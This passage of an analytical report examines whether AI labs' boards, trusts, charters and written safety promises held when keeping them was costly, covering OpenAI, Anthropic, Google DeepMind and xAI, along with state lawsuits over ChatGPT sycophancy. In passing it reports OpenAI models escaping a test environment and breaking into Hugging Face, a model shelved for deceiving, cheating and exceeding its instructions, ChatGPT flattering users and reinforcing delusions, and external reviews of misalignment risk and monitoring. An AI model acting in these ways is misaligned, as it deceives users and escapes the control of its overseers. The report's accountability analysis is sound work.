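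For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok built on users' delusions without prompting and discouraged people from seeking professional help. It also found that companions meant for teenagers became less safe as conversations went on.

OpenAI had seen the risks of companions much earlier. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs, and when Replika began charging for erotic messages, some wrote that they depended on their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff argued about whether to allow this, and some said adults should be free to choose. The two companies parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research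 there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2025 OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits over sycophancy

On 12 June 2026, the attorneys general of 42 US states served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on user engagement, retention, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage with the states. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing.

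Eight states went further on 14 October and filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing with their parents what they have told it. No court has ruled on these claims.

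The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and the company faces dozens of private suits.

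OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants industry-wide rules. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar purposes. Those figures are reassuring about typical use, but they are compatible with a few teenagers using it heavily. If 99 teenagers in 100 use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for five hours, the average is only about 13 minutes.

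The states will have difficulty proving from the April 2025 update alone that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people. OpenAI says the flattery was a side effect it didn't test for, and it withdrew the update within days, far faster than Instagram changed its break reminder. The states would have a better case if they could show what OpenAI's leaders knew in December 2025, when those leaders asked for better use of the same signals, and whether the safeguards OpenAI was relying on worked.

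## Has control by a nonprofit, trust or public benefit charter held at AI labs?

When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a nonprofit with a duty to humanity controlled the company. Other labs have tried a trust that chooses directors, or a charter that names a public purpose. Their founders expected investors and rivals to push the companies away from their aims, and wanted a legal check on that pressure.

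### When a commitment counts as held

A structural commitment has held only if the company stood to gain from breaking it but kept it without rewriting it first, and someone not bound by the commitment can check the company's record.

Suppose the photo app promises never to sell users' pictures. If nobody offers to buy them, the company gives up nothing by keeping the promise. If a buyer offers $50 million and the company first changes the promise to "never without notice", it can notify users and then sell the pictures, which the original promise ruled out. If only the company's own lawyers can read its contracts, users can't check whether it has kept its promise.

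Sincere and insincere companies look the same until someone makes an offer, so an untested commitment counts as neither a success nor a failure. Suppose half the companies that promise not to sell are sincere and would refuse an offer nine times in ten, while the rest would refuse two times in ten. An outsider should then put the chance that a given company is sincere at 50 percent, even after ten years without an offer. That chance rises to 82 percent if the company refuses one offer and falls to 11 percent if it accepts.

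A board that has recorded few objections may still influence a lab's decisions, since staff may not propose something they know it would block. But staff may also be proposing whatever they like because the board never objects.

### OpenAI's profit caps

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it began with a conversation about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for humanity instead of private profit. AGI is AI that outperforms people at most kinds of valuable work. The founders chose a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and incorporated it in 2015.

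Four years later OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, so it set up a company that could take investment. The nonprofit controlled this company, and a cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigned against removing the caps, said they were meant to send excess value to humanity.

The caps on investors' returns mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps, and the nonprofit now holds a 26 percent stake instead.

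In a simplified version with no other shareholders, let C be the most that all investors together could receive under the caps, and V the total the company eventually pays out. Once V exceeds C, the nonprofit would receive V − C under the caps and 0.26V from the stake. It does better with the stake until V reaches about 1.35 times C, and worse after that. If C were $1 trillion and V were $5 trillion, it would get $1.3 trillion from the stake instead of $4 trillion under the caps. The stake is valuable in ordinary outcomes, but the founders wrote the caps for extraordinary ones, and OpenAI dropped them while its value was rising fast.

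### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power by firing Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

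An independent review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. So the reversal wasn't a case of OpenAI choosing profit over safety, and the board may have been wrong about Altman or bad at explaining itself. But it does show how little the board could do with legal power alone. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make employees stay and work for his replacement, and without the staff they would have had very little left to govern.

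The firing also reportedly led investors to balk at nonprofit control, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. In 2024, OpenAI began planning to remove that control.

### What the attorneys general saved

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had no stake in OpenAI's profits and could object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and Bonta worked with her. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that its nonprofit would keep control, as Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition opposed to the original plan, noted in a letter to both officials.

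The final deal made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, of which these matter most:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
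- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

The Not For Private Gain coalition counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still thought the restructuring ran against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

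Nonprofit control survived at OpenAI when giving it up would have been profitable, though in a rewritten and weaker form. OpenAI deserves limited credit, because it first planned to end that control. The attorneys general had the standing to object, could see documents the public couldn't, and lost nothing if investors were unhappy.

### Two independent directors out of eleven

A year after the deal, critics graded OpenAI's compliance with it in the *OpenAI Report Card*. They complained that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and that OpenAI added the second independent director "at the last minute".

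The count matches other accounts, but the complaint about timing is unfair. OpenAI appointed the second director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would also join the safety committee and observe the company's board without a vote. OpenAI met this condition, as anyone can check, but doing so required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under pressure.

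The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem, because a director who approves a launch at the company then has to judge the same launch on behalf of the nonprofit. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, which ought to help, but OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety issues, and a target for daily users, for example, might not.

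### The committee that can halt a release

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee can overrule the decision. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays and that nobody had pushed back.

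Kolter's sworn testimony that the committee delayed models is the best public evidence that any of these structures has made a lab give something up, since a delay gives rivals time. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His testimony is consistent with either a three-day wait for missing paperwork or a three-month wait over a dangerous ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about that, or about earlier escapes, before the break-in. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

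The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors receive, but this helps only if the warning reaches the directors. The engineers' doubts at NASA often didn't get that far up.

### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission during the restructuring. An earlier tax return gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and a later one left out both the reference to safety and the clause about financial return.

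OpenAI can reply that its 2018 charter, which the letter to California quotes, already used the shorter wording, giving the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), used the same words in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The attorneys general also required the company to keep the nonprofit's existing mission, which Delaware describes as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

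So the new wording didn't release OpenAI from a legal duty, and the campaign makes too much of the change. But the old sentence had the advantage of making it explicit to staff that financial return was not supposed to limit them, which the charter's mission sentence doesn't do.

### What Anthropic's charter requires

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit above it. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, the company told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

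A duty to balance gives directors a lot of freedom, so it allows restraint but rarely compels it. If delaying a model would cost $5 billion, directors could justify the delay by citing the company's purpose, or justify the release by citing the stockholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

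A public benefit corporation's balancing duty is also hard for outsiders to enforce. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over it. No official acts on humanity's behalf in these cases, as Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings did in the case of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic's answer to this weakness is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock, Class T, that the company created to let the trustees elect and remove some of its directors. The trust's share of the board grew over time, and its stock now "generally" lets it choose a majority.

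Stokel-Walker and others say that Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors alone and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. If Ortutay is right, the trustees can't choose a board majority that the founders oppose.

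Anthropic's seven founders control the other shareholders' board seats through a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away almost all their ordinary stock and keep this power, which ends only once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

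This protects Anthropic well against impatient investors, but not against the founders' own ambitions or the fear of falling behind. Zuckerberg, for example, controlled Meta and still put the interaction score first in 2020.

### Who can change the trust?

The trust's drafters allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent, as they explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They had a decent reason, since the design was an experiment and a trust that nobody could correct might itself go wrong. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

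Outsiders couldn't settle the question because they couldn't read the terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that the provisions governing the trust were still undisclosed. That month, the blogger loops reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

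The share sale changed the balance again, because Anthropic created another class of stock that gives employees a vote on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trustees' power depends on the goodwill of people who own a great deal of Anthropic stock. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023, and they sided with the chief executive.

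### What the trust has done so far

The trustees have appointed directors, including the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. There is no public case of them removing a director, or of the directors they appointed stopping a launch that the founders wanted.

They have also left some of their power unused. One of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026, and loops found it still empty on 7 October. For about five months, the trust had therefore chosen only half of the board, rather than the majority it was supposed to choose. With three directors on each side, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. His vote is not known to have decided any dispute, and finding a good director takes time.

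Even an active trust would have trouble with drift. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can replace directors, who can replace executives, who decide how to train Claude. That power might work against one reckless decision that everybody can see, but it is poorly suited to stopping 150 small ones, none of which would justify firing anyone. OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control and still didn't stop the flattering update.

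Anthropic's structure is therefore untested. Going public should eventually test it, because investors now price the company every day and a costly delay would show up in the share price. Before the sale, Reuters reporters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, and DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for independence under a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered one used by nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. The lab's founders had little leverage because Google already owned and funded it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, wrote their governance rules before taking their largest investments.

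Musk's company xAI gave up its public benefit duty. It registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024 for abandoning its mission. Nobody has pointed to a decision that the duty was blocking, so xAI seems to have dropped the duty before it was tested. Nevada's records were public, but the change did not make news for more than a year.

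| Structure | Power on paper | Occasion of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Dismiss the chief executive | Altman's firing, November 2023 | Did not hold: reversed in four days, though the dispute wasn't about safety |
| OpenAI's profit caps | Send returns above the cap to the nonprofit | Restructuring, 2025 | Did not hold: replaced by a 26 percent stake |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Appoint and remove all company directors | Plan to end it, 2024–25 | Held in part: rewritten, and saved by two attorneys general |
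| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt a release | Two formal requests for delay | Apparently held, but outsiders can't check the details |
| Anthropic's benefit charter | Lets directors weigh the public good against profit | None known | Untested |
| Anthropic's trust | Choose most directors, perhaps with the founders' consent for one | None known | Untested |
| DeepMind's proposed independence | None, because Google never agreed to it | Talks with Google, until 2021 | Never existed |
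| xAI's benefit status | Required directors to consider a public benefit | None known | Dropped by May 2024 |

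## Which written promises have AI labs kept when keeping them was costly?

AI labs have also promised in writing to hold back unsafe models, pay for safety research and refuse certain uses. These promises are easier to judge than a board's influence, because anyone can compare the wording before and after a promise became hard to keep. As with the boards and trusts, a promise counts as kept only if the lab gave something up to keep it, did not rewrite it first, and let outsiders check.

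### The model OpenAI shelved

In May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Sixteen months later, one of its models failed to meet that standard.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

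OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The shelving therefore delayed its next top model by about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. That was a real but not huge setback in a market where OpenAI had released three models in September alone.

The quick release of GPT-6.2 doesn't make shelving GPT-6.1 meaningless, because a release rule is supposed to delay a model until someone fixes it. The rule worked if GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, but if OpenAI relaxed the tests, it only postponed the problem. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and a pass mark set in advance, to tell which happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes a section on deception, but OpenAI still chooses the pass mark.

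OpenAI might have shelved the model even without a promise. Businesses don't want an agent that acts without permission in their email and files, and California's attorney general was already investigating OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. A model that flatters users would be a harder test of the promise, because users like flattery. A lasting slowdown would be a stronger sign than one shelved model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

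### OpenAI's pause in August

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development of a Critical model while it worked on those safeguards.

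On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. Many other Astra workloads had to wait until they met tougher security rules. New monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

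So OpenAI seems to have given something up by following the rule, though it would have had to make some of these changes anyway after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided for itself when the pause could end. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, 27 days after the finding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's own safety advisers recommend which safeguards are sufficient, but its leaders can reject the recommendation.

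On the day it described the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It's reasonable to update a rule written before anyone had such a model, but OpenAI is rewriting its rule for Critical models while it has Critical models to sell.

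OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that labs should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case as an aspiration, meaning the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use. Nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI would stop a run because the safety argument for it was weak.

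### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but not in response to ordinary competition.

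Anthropic rolled the promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Time reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, every lab can sincerely believe it isn't clearly ahead, so a rule like this might never make anyone stop.

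Competitors kept pace between the two versions, and the United States passed no federal law to bind them. No disaster or near miss occurred in that time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the world could become less safe.

The photo app had the same problem with its evening message, and the argument is reasonable. Changing a promise openly is also better than keeping one on paper that nobody at the company intends to honour. But competition was the reason to make a binding promise. This one fails the test because Anthropic rewrote it before it could constrain the company.

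Anthropic had done this before on a smaller scale. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the model's required security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with sophisticated access.

Anthropic did release that model with filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, although it wasn't certain the model was dangerous enough to need them. The precaution had drawbacks, since such filters use computing power and sometimes refuse harmless requests. But for about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to want such a weapon. The gap looks more like drift than a decision, and Anthropic disclosed it in its own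 report.

### What METR could and couldn't check

Anthropic's policy now relies more on disclosure. The company publishes regular reports on the risks its models pose and has outsiders review them. A trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), found a very low risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

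METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

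Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, which counts in its favour. But a critical review doesn't stop a training run. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, training more capable ones removes the main protection, which is the situation the 2023 promise was written for.

METR examined another part of the report in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. A lab that sets a threshold, judges whether it has crossed it and can revise it between reports has a lot of room to reach a convenient answer, even if it is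 honest.

METR had far more access for this second review, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

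春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. Dario Amodei had promised such access in September, comparing it to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, works from a building that also hosts lab employees, by its own account employs people with strong social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority. The objection about independence has some merit, but METR's published criticism suggests that its staff's friendships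 haven't silenced it.

### Google DeepMind's conditional framework

Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise to stop. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, said that if safeguards weren't ready in time, Google would pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols". The February 2025 version said only that the response "may involve" a pause if the available safeguards might not be enough. It added that Google's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

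Between the two, Google and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. Each company sets its own limits, so the promise may not be stricter than their own policies, even though it sounds stricter than all of them. Google is honest about the competitive trap in stating its condition, but the condition also lets it loosen its rules whenever a rival does. If OpenAI and Google both make their safeguards depend on others keeping theirs, one careless release could lead both to weaken their rules.

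### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If a lab sets aside 20 of its 100 chips and then doubles its stock every year, it has 800 chips after three years, and the team's 20 are 2.5 percent of them. OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team,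 less than a year into its planned four years.

OpenAI never published the figures, so outsiders rely on accounts from people who worked there. The promise was to a particular effort, which ended, although OpenAI could say that it spread the work across other teams, and some of it surely continued.

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, just before the Hugging Face break-in, Preparedness. All three ended in reorganizations, as Facebook's Civic Integrity team did. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, but it is harder to hold a company to a general increase than to a percentage.

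### Limits on weapons and surveillance

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been its only reason for withdrawing.

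In February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it wouldn't do with AI, and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. People can reasonably believe that democracies need AI weapons. But employees and customers could tell from the old list exactly what Google would refuse, whereas almost any weapons contract could fit the new principles.

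OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The new policy banned using its services to develop weapons or hurt people, but did not ban other military work.

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court instead of changing its terms.

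This is the clearest case of a lab keeping a costly promise. Anthropic knew in advance what it could lose, kept the wording anyway and took the loss publicly. The refusal also won it admirers and new users, which offset some of the loss. It covered only two uses, and Anthropic was willing to support plenty of other military work, including intelligence analysis and planning operations. In the same month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Pausing could make a lab fall behind its competitors, which is a bigger risk than losing some customers by refusing two uses.

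### Promises about attention

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it didn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people did what they came to do. In January 2026 it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and shortened the earlier statement to "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Two years earlier, Altman had called ads a "last resort".

Much depends on what the promise leaves out. Ad revenue equals

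users × conversations per user × ads per conversation × price per ad.

The formula doesn't include time spent. OpenAI's growth target in late 2025 was 5 percent more daily users. If each user sees as many ads as before, meeting that target brings in 5 percent more ad revenue, even if nobody stays longer. OpenAI can therefore keep its promise about time while pursuing daily visits, as the photo app and Facebook did. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the ad tests began, warned in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes.

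Ads don't have to lead there, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a good tent and buys one from an ad may be well served in one short conversation, as a good mall serves a shopper in Thakur's comparison. The promise will face a real test when OpenAI finds a change that raises ad revenue and time spent but leaves people less satisfied. Outsiders won't see what OpenAI chooses unless it publishes the experiment or a court obtains it, which might happen in the lawsuits over sycophancy.

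Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that ads would give the company a reason to keep people talking. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Users can check whether Anthropic has kept the promise by opening the app. Keeping it has cost Anthropic little so far, because most of its money comes from businesses and subscribers, but it would become costly if growth in those sales stalled.

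### When state law turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under this approach companies design their own risk practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the government gets power to verify what they claim. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform stricter rules later. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and New York's will require incident reports within 72 hours.

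Under SB 53, a lab that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the lab can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when SB 53 was already in force.

Labs can also leave their stricter promises out of the documents they publish to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the California and European rules. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This is a sensible way to experiment with stricter rules, but the promises most likely to require sacrifices from OpenAI may remain voluntary.

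The fines are small relative to revenue. New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even the smallest of those companies takes in $1 million every 18 hours. Embarrassment and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents, but both depend on someone discovering the violation.

Audits would help with that, because an auditor can compare a lab's records with its promises instead of relying on what the lab chooses to report. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If an auditor had visited Anthropic once a year on a random date, the visit would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within the eleven-month gap in its filters, though the auditor would still have had to think of checking the contractors' chats. An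 auditor could also check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

An audit required by law would answer Gyges's main objection to METR, since a lab couldn't cancel it. Concerns about independence would remain if the lab chooses and pays the auditor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California's governor for independent audits and shutdown controls. That request is consistent with OpenAI being willing to accept limits as long as its rivals face them too.

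These laws deal with catastrophic risks, so they don't cover promises about advertising, flattery and time spent. Consumer protection law can cover those promises if a company's statements are false. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

In the verdicts below, "weakened" means the lab replaced a promise with a softer one, and "broken" means it stopped doing what it had promised, whether or not it announced the change.

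| Promise | What tested it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: block launches over deception and other behaviour (2025) | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held, though outsiders can't check the pass mark |
| OpenAI: pause development of Critical models until safeguards are ready | Astra, August 2026 | Apparently held, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards and is rewriting the rule |
| Anthropic: pause training if safety procedures fall behind (2023) | Competition, February 2026 | Weakened |
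| Anthropic: run bioweapon filters on its most capable models (2025) | Contractors' chats, 2025–26 | Broken for contractors, by an apparent oversight |
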